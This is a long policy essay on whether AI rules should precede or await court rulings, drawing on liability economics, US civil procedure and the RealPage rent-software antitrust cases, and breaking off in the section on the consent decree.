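# Should AI rules wait for litigation outcomes or precede them?

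## What does waiting for litigation mean?

Legislators can write rules for an artificial intelligence (AI) system before any court has ruled on it, or they can wait, which means leaving the system to existing law, watching the lawsuits, and legislating afterwards if they still see a need. A statute or regulation that sets out beforehand what people may do is an advance rule (lawyers say "ex ante"). Liability after harm ("ex post") is responsibility that a court assigns once an injured person has sued. State lawmakers in the United States face this choice constantly. They introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150 (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026, *Mapping AI Policy*).

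Waiting is sometimes a declared policy. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a set of recommendations to Congress, adopts it for copyright. The administration believes that developers may lawfully train AI models on copyrighted works but accepts that others disagree. It wants Congress to leave the dispute to the courts, follow the precedents as they appear, and then consider whether any gaps need filling. On child safety, the same recommendations call for new statutory duties on AI platforms without waiting for litigation, so the administration decides issue by issue whether to wait.

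Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, gave a similar reason in May 2025 for vetoing a bill that would have banned many of the algorithms landlords use to set rents. In his veto letter, quoted by the Colorado Sun (2025), he wrote that collusion between landlords was wrong but already illegal under Colorado's Antitrust Act, and that violators "should be held accountable" under that law. He also worried that the ban would outlaw useful tools and drive some landlords out of the market. By then, Colorado's attorney general, the US Department of Justice and seven other states were suing RealPage, the best-known seller of rent-setting software.

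### Existing law in the meantime

Many existing laws still apply to AI while a legislature waits. Antitrust statutes forbid competitors to fix prices, whatever tool they use. Civil-rights statutes forbid employers to discriminate by race, sex, age or disability, and consumer-protection statutes forbid deceptive business practices. The White House would let states keep enforcing general laws of this kind against AI companies, even while asking Congress to override many state laws written specifically for AI.

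It is uncertain how old statutes apply to new systems. If competing landlords each follow the recommendations of a program that uses private data from all of them, have they agreed on prices? If software gives a job applicant a low score because of age, is the software's seller liable, or only the employer? Congress did not have these cases in mind when it wrote the statutes. Legislators who wait for litigation are hoping that judges will answer such questions when plaintiffs sue.

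### The course of a US civil case

A civil case begins with a complaint, in which the plaintiff describes an injury, explains how the defendant caused it and asks for a remedy, usually money or an order to stop. Defendants in federal court generally have 21 days to respond, according to the judiciary's guide for journalists. Legislators do read complaints, which can be well researched, but a complaint contains one side's allegations, and no court has yet ruled on them.

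Many defendants respond with a motion to dismiss. They may argue that the court has no authority over them, that the plaintiff delivered the papers improperly, that the plaintiff has suffered no injury the courts recognise (a lack of standing), or that the facts in the complaint would break no law even if they were true. The judge takes the plaintiff's factual allegations as given when deciding the motion. If the judge denies it, legislators learn that existing law could reach the system if the plaintiff proves the facts, but the judge has not yet ruled on the merits, meaning whether the defendant broke the law. If the judge grants it because no law covers the conduct, the dismissal may reveal a gap that only a legislature can fill. Legislators learn nothing about the technology from a dismissal over improperly delivered papers.

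A judge can also issue a preliminary injunction, an order that blocks a law or practice while the case goes on. The defendant is sometimes a government. Curl and Rozenshtein point to federal courts that blocked California's and Hawaii's laws on election deepfakes because the laws were so broad that they could have discouraged parody and satire. Legislators who act first may therefore still have to wait for a court to decide whether their statute survives.

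The next stage is discovery, in which each side can compel the other to provide documents, data, source code and sworn testimony. This may be the most informative stage for AI systems, since the seller usually holds the evidence of how the software works. But the exchange is private. Journalists have no right to attend depositions, where lawyers question witnesses under oath, and the evidence exchanged does not automatically become part of the trial record. Legislators see it only if someone later files it in open court or a judge unseals it.

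When many people have the same claim, the plaintiffs may ask the judge to certify them as a group so that they can proceed together. In the usual class action for money, everyone who fits the description is included unless they opt out. In a collective action, which US law uses for age-discrimination claims, people have to opt in. In May 2025 a federal judge in California granted preliminary certification in *Mobley v. Workday*, a suit by job applicants who say that Workday's screening software rejected them because of their age. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine explains that this is the first of two steps and that the bar for it is low. The judge found only that the complaint described applicants in similar situations. The judge examines the evidence closely only after discovery, when employers typically ask the court to break up the collective. The group in *Mobley* could include millions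 of people, which puts pressure on Workday, but the ruling did not establish that the software discriminates. A legislator could easily misread such a ruling, because newspapers often report certification as a defeat for the company.

Summary judgment is usually the first chance for a ruling on the merits. Either side can ask the judge to decide all or part of the case without a trial by arguing that no material fact is in dispute and the law favours that side. Whatever the judge leaves undecided can go to trial, where the plaintiff has to show a jury of six to twelve people, or a judge sitting alone, that the claim is more likely true than not. A trial before a judge is more useful to a legislator because the judge has to set out findings of fact and explain the legal conclusion, while a jury normally gives no reasons for its verdict.

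The losing side can appeal, and appeals matter because a trial court's decision binds only the parties, while an appellate decision also binds the lower courts beneath it. Appellate courts can also reverse what earlier rulings seemed to settle. In a case about an amusement park that took a child's fingerprints, an intermediate Illinois court held that people could not sue under the state's biometric privacy act without showing harm beyond the violation itself. In 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court held that they could.

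The parties can settle at any point in this sequence, even after a verdict. The American Bar Association's *Steps in a Trial* notes that a settlement usually contains no statement that either side was right or wrong. The parties often keep the terms and the evidence private. A consent decree, which is a settlement that the judge enters as a court order, is more public, but it binds only the parties and usually involves no admission of wrongdoing.

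"Waiting for the outcome" can mean several things. Strictly, an outcome is a merits ruling, ideally one upheld on appeal. Advocates and companies often use the word more loosely, for a denied motion to dismiss, a certified class or a large settlement. A legislator who promises to wait should say which kind of outcome they mean, because merits rulings are rare.

### Why most cases end without a ruling

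U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts―Civil Cases Terminated, by Action Taken* shows how rare trials have become. Federal trial courts closed 407,379 civil cases in the year to September 2025, and 1,681 of them, or 0.4%, reached trial, down from 4.3% in 1990. A small part of the decline comes from one category of personal-injury suits, which made up about 162,000 of the closed cases and almost never went to trial. Without them the share is about 0.6%. Trials were slightly more common in the areas of law that matter most for rent-setting and hiring software. U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts–Civil Cases Terminated, by Nature of Suit and Action Taken* lists trials in 6 of 607 private antitrust cases and 98 of 10,185 private employment cases under the civil-rights heading, about 1% in each.

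These figures understate the number of merits rulings because the tables do not separately count cases that judges decide on summary judgment. Even so, U.S. Courts says the "overwhelming majority" of civil cases end before trial, through a judge's order or a settlement.

Cost and delay explain much of why cases settle. U.S. Courts' *Civil Cases* says that judges encourage parties to settle to avoid both. Among civil cases that went to trial in the year to June 2026, the median wait from filing was 33.7 months, according to U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Court — Judicial Caseload Profile*. A software company has another reason to settle. It sells the same product to many customers, so a ruling against it would help the next plaintiff much more than a payment without a ruling would. Defendants may well be most eager to settle early in the cases that would teach legislators the most.

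### Four possible orders

Courts and legislatures can take their turns in different orders. Four technologies illustrate four of them, though none is a pure example.

Rent-setting software collects rental data from landlords, often including unpublished data, and recommends what each should charge. Lawsuits over it mostly came before new laws. Tenants and then governments sued RealPage under antitrust laws much older than the software, while legislatures were still considering bills like Colorado's.

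Biometric systems recognise people by measurements of the body, such as fingerprints or the geometry of a face. Illinois passed a statute regulating them in 2008, before there was much litigation to learn from. It left enforcement largely to private lawsuits, in which judges had to work out what the statute meant.

Police face recognition compares a face in a photograph or video with a database of known faces. Several cities banned it without waiting for courts to decide when police may use it. Minneapolis's council voted for a ban in February 2021. States also moved towards broad bans at first, then backtracked, according to MultiState's *How Facial Recognition Regulation Previews AI Policy Battles*.

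Rules and lawsuits have advanced together for hiring software, which scores, ranks or recommends job applicants. New York City requires bias audits of "automated employment decision tools," and Illinois and California have adopted their own rules. Meanwhile, *Mobley* has been going through federal court under twentieth-century civil-rights statutes.

### Who can enforce a statute

Whether a statute ever produces a court ruling depends heavily on who may enforce it. Legislators can let private people sue, through a clause called a private right of action. They can reserve enforcement for a public lawyer, usually the state attorney general. Or they can assign it to an agency, which may write detailed rules, hear cases itself and issue orders. Judges then get involved only when someone challenges the agency's decision.

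Congress has used agencies, lawsuits and combinations of the two to enforce its laws. *Legislating for Litigation*, an article in the *California Law Review*, contrasts the National Labor Relations Act of 1935, which gave frontline enforcement to an administrative body, with the job-discrimination provisions of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which relied on lawsuits. The Clean Air Amendments of 1970 combined agency rules with suits by the government and citizens. Private parties brought more than 95% of the federal civil cases based on a statute in 2017.

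Biometric privacy offers something close to a controlled comparison. Texas and Illinois both require companies to notify people and get their consent before collecting biometric data. In Texas only the attorney general can sue, for up to $25,000 per violation. In Illinois anyone whose rights a company has violated can sue for statutory damages of up to $5,000, without having to prove a loss. *Rip Van Wrinkle*, a 2022 comparison by the law firm Perkins Coie, counted more than 1,400 proposed class actions under the Illinois act in five years. Texas had by then brought its first and only case, filed that February against Meta over face recognition on Facebook. The case ended in 2024 with a $1.4 billion settlement and no ruling on the merits to guide anyone else.

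Facebook also settled a similar Illinois class action, for $650 million, but only after a federal appeals court had held that collecting face data without consent is an injury people can sue over. The law professor Woodrow Hartzog, in *BIPA*, credits the private right of action with forcing judges to confront questions about privacy harm that they had long avoided. He argues that attorneys general have limited resources and many other duties, and are exposed to political pressure. Illinois remains the main source of biometric lawsuits, according to the law firm Venable's *Biometric Data in Focus* (2026). Most of those suits will also settle, but with enough of them, some reach an appellate court. A legislature waiting for rulings under a statute that only one official can enforce may wait a very long time.

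The choice of enforcer also seems to affect how legislators write the statute. *Legislating for Litigation* examined significant federal regulatory laws passed between 1947 and 2008. Where Congress relied heavily on lawsuits, it gave the substance more than twice as much attention in committee hearings and spelled out the policy in about twice as much detail. The article attributes this to legislators finding courts harder to steer than agencies, so they settle more questions in the statute itself. If that holds for state AI laws, a statute built for private suits will tend to define terms more precisely, and judges will have to apply those definitions even after the technology has changed.

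## What are the arguments for acting first and for waiting?

The economists who first studied this choice compared liability after harm with rules set in advance, and paid little attention to when a legislature should act. Their comparison is still the place to start, because a legislature that waits for lawsuits relies on liability in the meantime. Waiting therefore does little harm only where liability already restrains people reasonably well.

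### Where liability is enough

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), the economist Steven Shavell wrote that the choice between liability and regulation should depend on four things: whether officials or the people creating a risk know more about it, whether those people could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue them, and what each approach costs to run.

Shavell's companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), puts the first three into equations. A firm spends x on precautions, which lowers the probability p(x) of an accident that does harm h. The socially best x minimises x + p(x)h. Under liability, victims sue only with probability q and the firm cannot pay more than its assets y, so it minimises x + p(x) × q × min(h, y). If the harm is $10 million, victims sue half the time and the firm owns $4 million, the firm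 will take the precautions that would be best for a harm of $2 million.

A rule set in advance binds firms whether or not anyone sues, but officials do not know how dangerous each firm is. In the model, they set one standard for all firms, suited to a firm of average risk, so safer firms spend too much on precautions and riskier firms too little. The rule therefore does better than liability when suits are unlikely, when firms have too little money to cover the harm they might cause, or when firms pose similar risks. Otherwise liability does better, because each firm chooses its precautions based on what it knows about its own risk.

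Shavell's main conclusion is that combining regulation with liability usually works better than using either alone. Officials can set a lower safety standard when firms also face liability, because the riskiest firms will exceed it to avoid paying damages. Liability adds nothing if the threat of a suit is very weak, and regulation adds nothing if suits are certain and every firm can pay damages in full.

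Administrative costs support arguments on both sides. Shavell (2012) found that negligence law has a built-in enforcement advantage over regulation because courts act only when harm occurs, while inspectors have to check everyone. But each case is expensive. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, cites estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more on administration for every dollar a victim receives.

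Liability alone looks weak as a protection for biometric privacy. A person whose face data a company stores without consent may never find out, and the loss to each person is small. In an example from Shavell, a precaution costing a hundredth of the harm would prevent it, but the harm is smaller than the cost of suing, so nobody sues and the firm does not take the precaution. One remedy is to raise damages to offset the chance that a firm escapes suit. If only one victim in ten sues, the firm should pay ten times the harm. The statutory damages in Illinois's biometric act take a similar approach, although a flat sum cannot track the real odds of a suit. A legislature that had left biometrics to ordinary injury law would probably have waited for suits that few people had reason to file.

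An important limit of the model is that it assumes officials know how risks are spread across firms and how well precautions work, even though they do not know any single firm's risk. Legislators looking at a new AI system may know neither the spread of risks nor how well precautions work, and the argument for delay is that they could learn this by waiting.

### Rules, standards and who fills in the content

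The other classic analysis, Kaplow's (1992) *Rules Versus Standards*, defines rules and standards by timing. A law is a rule if lawmakers settle its content before people act, like a speed limit, and a standard if courts settle it afterwards, like a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. Rules usually take more effort to write because someone has to work out the answer in advance. Standards take more effort to use because drivers have to guess at the answer and courts have to work it out case by case. Rules are therefore better suited to conduct that recurs often. People are also more likely to obey a law if they can easily find out what it means beforehand. Kaplow treats the level of detail as a separate question, since both a rule and a court's application of a standard can be simple or complicated.

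Legislators who wait for litigation leave a standard in force and hope that judges will turn it into a rule. An appellate precedent roughly does that, but a settlement leaves the next company unsure what the standard requires.

The case for a rule on hiring software seems strong because employers run the same few products on very large numbers of applicants, but it is hard to decide what the rule should require. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that researchers have identified at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, many of them incompatible. If two groups differ in how many of their members would succeed in a job, a score generally cannot both mean the same thing for each group and have the same error rates for each. A lawsuit can establish how a product treats applicants and which kind of unfairness an old civil-rights statute forbids. Waiting therefore helps with questions of fact,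 but some of the hardest questions about hiring software, such as which kind of unfairness legislators ought to forbid, are choices between values that a lawsuit cannot settle.

### What delay does

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the best-known account of the timing problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a technology when it is young, but they cannot yet foresee what it will do. By the time its effects are plain, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge advised governments to favour decisions that can be cheaply corrected later, rather than always to act early.

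The dilemma applies only partly to police face recognition. Clearview AI, a company that built its database by copying billions of images from websites, had run nearly a million searches for US police by 2023. A department whose detectives depend on such searches will presumably fight a ban harder than one that has never bought them, so a city has reason to decide early. But a ban on police use is easy to reverse, because a department can start searching as soon as it ends, and several states retreated from theirs. The dilemma applies more strongly to products that millions of private users have built their work around.

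Delay also moves money between people. Posner and Gersen (2007) argue in *Timing Rules and Legal Institutions* that a law's date can matter as much as its content, because it determines when the benefits arrive and therefore who gets them. They see timing rules, such as constitutional limits on how fast a legislature may act, as a way to stop legislators from serving themselves at the public's expense and to correct bad deliberation.

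If rent-setting software raises rents, tenants pay more in every year of waiting, and a ban in year five helps only those renting by then. Landlords and the software's seller gain from each year of delay even if they expect to lose eventually, so they have a reason to recommend waiting whatever they believe about the law. Federal antitrust law reduces both problems by letting overcharged buyers recover three times their loss. But tenants collect only if someone sues and wins or settles, and a settlement may pay much less. Curl and Rozenshtein make a similar point about AI generally. Developers initially pay the costs of an advance rule and usually pass them on to customers, while victims bear the harm from waiting and must then seek compensation through a slow and uncertain process. People who cannot afford lawyers, or whose losses are too small to sue over, do worst.

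### Legislatures, agencies and courts

A legislature can act first by writing rules itself or by handing the question to specialists. Matthew Scherer's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2015) compares the institutions that could regulate AI. Legislatures have democratic authority but little technical knowledge or time. A summary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies describes agencies as bodies of subject-area specialists set up by legislation. Agencies can act before anyone is hurt. Courts are good at establishing what happened in a particular case, but they see only the cases that people bring, and only after the harm.

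Scherer's proposal combined the three. A legislature would create an agency to certify AI systems as safe. Makers of certified systems would face limited liability, while makers of uncertified systems would have to pay for harm even if they had been careful. This is close to Shavell's joint use of regulation and liability, but it adjusts liability to reward firms that submit to inspection.

In hiring software, Illinois's legislators, California's regulators and the federal court hearing *Mobley* already divide the labour without a plan for doing so. Scherer's comparison implies that each should do what it is good at, so the court would establish how one product treated one group of applicants and the regulators would use that finding. But the regulators cannot control when the court makes a finding, or whether it makes one at all.

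### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers to explore how long a legislature can reasonably wait for such a finding. Legislators think a practice is harmful with probability 0.6. If it is, it costs society 100 a year. A rule would eliminate the harm but cost 40 a year in compliance and lost usefulness, whether or not the practice is harmful. The legislators look ten years ahead, and after T years a court will correctly determine whether the practice is harmful. The baseline is never regulating.

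If they impose the rule now and keep it, the expected gain is 0.6 × 100 − 40 = 20 a year, or 200 over ten years.

If they wait, they gain nothing until year T. Then, with probability 0.6, they learn that the practice is harmful and adopt the rule, which gains 100 − 40 = 60 in each remaining year. The expected total is 0.6 × 60 × (10 − T), or 36 × (10 − T). This is 216 at T = 4 and 180 at T = 5, compared with 200 for a permanent rule. Waiting is therefore better only if the court decides within about 4.4 years.

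A third option is to impose the rule now and repeal it after T years if the practice proves harmless. With probability 0.6, the rule is right and gains 60 a year for the full ten years. With probability 0.4, it is a mistake and loses 40 a year for T years. The expected total is 360 − 16T.

| Court answers after | Rule now, for good | Wait, then decide | Rule now, repeal if harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
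| 2 years | 200 | 288 | 328 |
| 4 years | 200 | 216 | 296 |
| 5 years | 200 | 180 | 280 |
| 8 years | 200 | 72 | 232 |

For any T, the repealable rule beats waiting by 20T, because both lead to the right policy once the truth is known and the rule is worth an expected 20 a year until then. If the probability is 0.3 instead of 0.6, the rule loses an expected 10 a year and waiting is better. With that probability and T = 4, waiting yields 108, the repealable rule 68 and the permanent rule −100. So if legislators really can repeal the rule, and will learn as much with it as without it, they need only ask whether its expected benefits exceed its costs, given what they know today.

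Both conditions are doubtful. Legislatures often leave bad statutes in place because changing them takes time and votes. With the original numbers and T = 4, acting first yields 200 + 96r, where r is the probability that the legislature repeals a mistaken rule. This still beats the 216 from waiting if r is more than one in six. That threshold is low, though some statutory definitions have failed to meet it.

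The more serious problem is lost learning. If the rule removes the practice altogether, the practice harms nobody, nobody sues, and legislators learn nothing from the courts. The rule is then permanent, and worth 200 compared with 216 for waiting. A ban is much worse for learning than a rule that allows the practice under conditions, such as required testing or record-keeping. If other places continue the practice, one city's ban prevents little learning.

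The example also overstates the value of waiting, because it assumes that the court always answers, when most cases settle. If the truth instead comes out at year 4 only with probability m, and without an answer the legislators adopt the rule anyway on their original odds, waiting is worth 120 + 96m. That beats the permanent rule only if m exceeds five in six, and very few kinds of litigation produce an informative merits ruling that reliably. However, the example also leaves out a benefit of waiting, since the threat of a suit may make companies more careful while the legislature holds off.

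### Can liability manage AI in the meantime?

AI lawyers disagree about how useful the threat of liability is. The law professor Gabriel Weil is an enthusiastic supporter of it. *The case for AI liability* (Weil, 2025) argues that advance rules, unlike liability, require some agreement about how dangerous AI is, which neither experts nor politicians have. Under liability, a company that thinks its system is safe can release it, and it will pay little if it is right and in proportion to the damage if it is wrong. Weil adds that liability protects bystanders, who cannot punish a careless developer by taking their business elsewhere, and that it rewards precautions no regulator has thought of.

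This is a good argument for strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. It is a weaker argument for waiting, because existing law mostly does not work that way. In most accident cases the victim has to prove negligence, meaning a lack of reasonable care. Weil expects courts to ask only whether a company followed established safety practices, and they are unlikely to ask whether it should have built the system at all. He helped design a Rhode Island bill to close this gap. It would make developers liable when an AI system does something that would be wrongful if a person did it, provided that neither the user nor any business that modified the system intended or could have foreseen it. But a legislature that passes such a bill has acted first, by deciding who pays for the harm while leaving companies to choose their precautions.

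Weil was replying to the lawyer Kevin Frazier, whose essay *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that it is premature to rely on liability while norms around AI are still forming. Frazier worries that judges without technical training might accidentally shape how the technology develops, and that state attorneys general may lack the expertise to enforce new statutes. He would prefer that Congress stop the states from setting different rules. Weil accepts that governments know little about managing AI risk but concludes that the companies, which know more, should bear the cost of being wrong. Shavell's first factor supports Weil on this point, but it does not resolve the worry about judges. Under strict liability a court still has to decide whether the system caused the injury, and under negligence it also has to decide what good practice was.

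Critics of lawsuits also complain about expense and vagueness. *America's Litigation Addiction Threatens Its AI Leadership*, from the free-market R Street Institute, puts lawyers and overhead at 70 to 80 cents of every dollar spent on injury claims. That is $2.33 to $4 for each dollar that reaches a victim, well above the minimum of $1 that Shavell reports. Neither figure includes the accidents that the fear of a suit prevents, so neither can settle whether the system is worth the money. The complaint about vagueness seems stronger, because a developer who learns only after years of litigation what counted as responsible may avoid useful products or release defensive ones, and the ruling may concern a product that no longer exists.

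R Street wants baselines settled in advance, including testing protocols for high-stakes uses and disclosure that grows with the risk. These would come mostly from industry standards, backed by general laws such as consumer protection. *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2009) presents a formal version of this position. It shows that when courts make mistakes, the risk of being wrongly found liable discourages firms from entering a market or inventing things. A government can then increase useful activity by setting safety standards beforehand and reducing or removing liability for firms that meet them.

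Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, suggests that developers accept such a bargain. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, he describes doing nothing as the riskiest course for the industry, since judges, juries and legal scholars built modern liability law largely without legislative votes and could extend it to AI in the same way. While a legislature waits, the courts may change the law, and legislators may then have to argue about whether to undo a precedent.

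Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) give the most balanced account in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*. They see advantages in tort law, the part of civil law that deals with injuries. It already covers AI developers without a new statute, it adapts case by case, and lobbyists find many courts harder to influence than one agency. But victims may not be able to trace an injury to a particular system, final judgments can take years or decades, and most good claims settle. Liability may also discourage a company from investigating its own product, because the records could help a plaintiff prove negligence. Van der Merwe and colleagues would prefer to have both regulation and liability, but would choose regulation if they could have only one. They are also wary of giving companies that follow the rules a shield from liability, since a shielded company has less reason to do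 better than the rules require.

Their account seems the most persuasive of these, partly because they treat liability as working alongside rules, an approach Shavell's model supports, and partly because they concede that courts have produced little guidance so far. But their account concerns the most powerful general-purpose models. Liability deserves somewhat more credit for rent-setting or hiring software, where existing statutes already define the wrong and defendants can usually pay.

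### How much evidence should come first?

In 2025 the same disagreement continued in a debate over "evidence-based" AI policy. In *Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Rishi Bommasani and colleagues called for legislation guided by scientific understanding rather than hype. They also wanted policy to produce evidence, for example by encouraging companies to test models before release, requiring them to disclose their safety practices, monitoring harms after release, and protecting outside researchers who look for flaws.

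In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper and colleagues agreed that evidence is indispensable but warned that requiring very strong evidence before acting leads governments to neglect risks that are new or hard to study. They also noted that companies can call for more evidence to delay regulation, as tobacco companies did in the 1960s and fossil-fuel companies did in the 1980s. They concluded that regulation should first aim to learn about the risks, and listed 15 goals for doing so.

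Both groups want laws that require companies to disclose information, so they agree more than their titles suggest. They differ mainly on who should bear the burden of proof while the evidence is incomplete. Supporters of a high bar can answer Casper's history by noting that industries have also faced rules based on fears that proved unfounded, and that a speculative rule imposes costs every year it remains in force. Both points are true, so the calculation should include the cost of the rule. In the worked example, a rule's expected benefit exceeds its cost once the probability of harm passes 0.4. A more expensive rule would need stronger evidence, and an inexpensive reporting requirement would need much less evidence.

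Legislators who wait for a court ruling rely on a standard of proof designed for a different decision. The civil standard, more likely true than not, makes sense for deciding whether one defendant should pay, but legislators are deciding whether to regulate a practice. A practice with a 45% chance of being harmful can be worth regulating, yet a plaintiff who could prove no more than that would lose. The loss would not prove the practice safe. Legislators could also read too much into a plaintiff's win, since a defendant can be liable for conduct that a general rule would cost too much to prevent.

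Discovery in a lawsuit can also force defendants to hand over documents that no legislative committee would get, but the plaintiffs' lawyers decide what to ask for with their own case in mind. The reporting duties that both groups favour would cover systems nobody has sued over yet.

### Harm that no court can undo

All of this assumes that society can make a mistake and then correct it. Curl and Rozenshtein argue that prevention is more valuable when the harm cannot be reversed, as with physical injury or interference in an election that cannot be rerun, and when it arrives too fast for a remedy. An attack on a power grid or a fake video released days before a vote would do its damage long before a court could hear the case. Curl and Rozenshtein also point out that prevention requires legislators to predict the harm, and that predictions about a technology with so many uses are likely to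 produce laws that are too broad.

Shavell's formula shows another reason liability fails for very large harms. Once h exceeds the firm's assets y, making the harm ten times worse doesn't change the firm's calculation, because it can't lose more than y. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that judges sometimes limit damages they regard as enormous, and that the companies most eager to release a powerful model may be the ones that most underestimate its danger. Ball, who opposes broad liability, agrees that it deters catastrophes only weakly, because managers tend to ignore such extreme costs. Insurance can help where someone can price the risk. Congress set up a compulsory insurance scheme for civilian nuclear power in 1957, but Ball notes that no good quantitative models of catastrophic AI risk exist.

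The same reasoning applies on a smaller scale to the four fields, but more strongly to some than to others. A court can refund an excessive rent with interest. It can compensate a rejected job applicant but cannot restore the lost career. Nobody can give back the nights an innocent person spent in jail after a false face match, or give someone new fingerprints. On this ground alone, the case for acting first is weaker for rent software than for police face recognition.

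California and New York passed laws on catastrophic harm from frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, before any such harm had led to a lawsuit. As a bill in 2025, New York's RAISE Act covered events such as mass casualties and billion-dollar damage. The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) that California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and protects whistleblowers. The New York act takes effect in January 2027 with a 72-hour reporting deadline for developers earning over $500 million a year.

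Both laws mostly require companies to write down and disclose what they do about the risk, and let them choose the precautions. This keeps the rules fairly cheap and lets officials go on learning, and the worked example favours acting early under those conditions. Frazier objects that companies may respond to laws of this type with "accountability theatre," generating paperwork without becoming safer. That could happen, and a published framework is weak protection if nobody checks it against what the company does. But the incident reports at least reach officials within days, when a lawsuit over the same incident would barely have begun.

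## What did the rent-software lawsuits establish?

Four years of lawsuits over rent-setting software have produced about $360 million for renters and a detailed settlement with RealPage, but very little legal precedent. No court has ruled on whether RealPage or its customers broke the law. The first merits ruling on rent-setting software favoured a competitor, Yardi, whose product works differently from RealPage's.

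### How the software sets a rent

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) is one of the fullest public descriptions of RealPage's software. The department had to publish it to explain its settlement with the company. RealPage sells three products, the most advanced of which is AI Revenue Management (AIRM).

AIRM starts by drawing data from the property-management programs landlords use to track leases, applications and payments. This data includes signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy forecasts, and much of it is private. Anyone can look up an advertised rent, but usually only the landlord knows what the last tenant agreed to pay after a discount, or how many leases will end next month.

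RealPage then trains statistical models on data from many landlords. One model predicts how likely a prospective tenant is to apply for an apartment in a given building. Two others predict how likely a current tenant is to renew, one before the landlord approves a renewal offer and one after.

Next, the software applies these models to a particular building. It groups similar apartments, such as two-bedroom units of a certain size, into a "floor plan." For each floor plan, it estimates supply and demand, compares them with the number of leases the landlord wants to sign, and uses a curve that relates rent to demand. If the building has less than two years of records, the software adds data from another building. It has also used competitors' rents to calculate a local price range. The software then recommends a rent for the floor plan and adjusts it to price individual apartments.

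Special rules, which RealPage calls guardrails, can override the calculation. One raises the recommended rent when a floor plan reaches its target occupancy. The Justice Department also alleged that the software would not recommend a rent below the bottom of the local range but would recommend one above the top. With a hypothetical range of $1,800 to $2,200, the software would recommend $1,800 in a slow month when the calculation gave $1,750, but could recommend $2,260 in a busy month when the calculation gave that amount.

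The landlord can accept the recommendation, override it, or set the software to accept recommendations automatically. RealPage also employs pricing advisors who help landlords with their settings.

### Why shared software might be price-fixing

A landlord who decides alone to charge a high rent does not break antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust statute, applies only to agreements that restrain trade, so a plaintiff has to show an agreement. The Justice Department alleged that landlords had agreed with RealPage to share sensitive data for use in pricing and to use its software as designed, knowing that this would align their rents. The department quoted the industry's phrase about a rising tide raising all ships.

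The theory of harm is that landlords compete less on price when their rent software uses competitors' private data. Without that data, a landlord with empty apartments has to guess, and may cut the rent or offer a free month to avoid losing a renter who is comparing buildings. If the software's data shows strong demand across town, landlords who use it have less reason to make such offers. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) on a later settlement with the landlord Willow Bridge, landlords compete harder on price when competitors' nonpublic data does not inform their rent recommendations.

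The department also accused RealPage of monopolising the market for the software itself, arguing that no competing seller could match its data without similar deals with landlords.

RealPage disputes the harm. Its lawyer Stephen Weissman said that the company's use of data had led to lower rents and fewer vacancies, according to ProPublica, the news organisation that first reported on the software. This is possible in principle, since a program that detects weak demand early could recommend cutting rents sooner. Prosecutors pointed to a landlord who told RealPage that it had raised rents by more than 25% within 11 months of adopting the software. This is some evidence that the software raised rents, but rents might also have risen in similar buildings that didn't use it.

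The plaintiffs alleged what lawyers call a hub-and-spoke conspiracy. Judge Michael Markman explained the idea in a *Mach v. Yardi* order attached to the *Proposed Final Judgment* of 2025 (Superior Court of California, County of Alameda). The hub is a central firm, here the software company, and the spokes are its separate agreements with competing landlords. A price-fixing conspiracy also needs a rim, an agreement among the landlords themselves. The rim need not be written down, and judges can infer it if each landlord joined a common plan and must have realised that others were joining too.

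A renter's case would be much easier to prove if the court treated the software as a way of fixing prices rather than a way of sharing data. Agreements between competitors on prices are illegal in themselves ("per se"), so the plaintiff need only prove the agreement, and the defendants cannot excuse it by showing that prices stayed low. Federal courts generally judge exchanges of information between competitors by their effects, as they do most other conduct, under the "rule of reason". The plaintiff then has to show harm to competition, which usually means defining a market, proving that the defendants have power in it and answering their claims about benefits.

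### From a news story to a settlement

In ProPublica's 2022 investigation, legal experts said that the way RealPage helped landlords set rents could lead to cartel-like behaviour. By early 2023, dozens of tenants had filed class actions against RealPage and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators, according to *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026). A federal court in Nashville, Tennessee, handled these suits together.

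The Justice Department and a group of states filed their own suit in North Carolina in August 2024 and added six large landlords in January 2025. The department continued the suit after the administration changed that month. Cortland, one of the landlords, settled on the day it became a defendant, and Greystar, the country's largest landlord, settled in August 2025. On November 24, 2025, the department and RealPage proposed a consent decree.

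The decree is now in force. *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (Dixon, 2026) reported that a federal judge in North Carolina approved it in May 2026. It was somewhat unclear whether the states were party to it. MLex's headline, *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026), included them, but the North Carolina attorney general's office told the local station WSOC-TV that the state's own case was still active. The Justice Department has since proposed settlements with two landlords, Willow Bridge in July and Pinnacle in September.

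The class actions ended in October 2026, when the Tennessee court gave final approval to settlements worth about $360 million. The judge found the settlements fair and permanently dismissed the class's claims against the settling companies, so no judge or jury will decide whether the software led to overcharges for those renters.

### The decree as a rule made by settlement

The decree reads like a technical regulation written for one company, and a legislature that wanted a rule for rent software could copy much of it. Most of its terms, set out in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025), restrict data.

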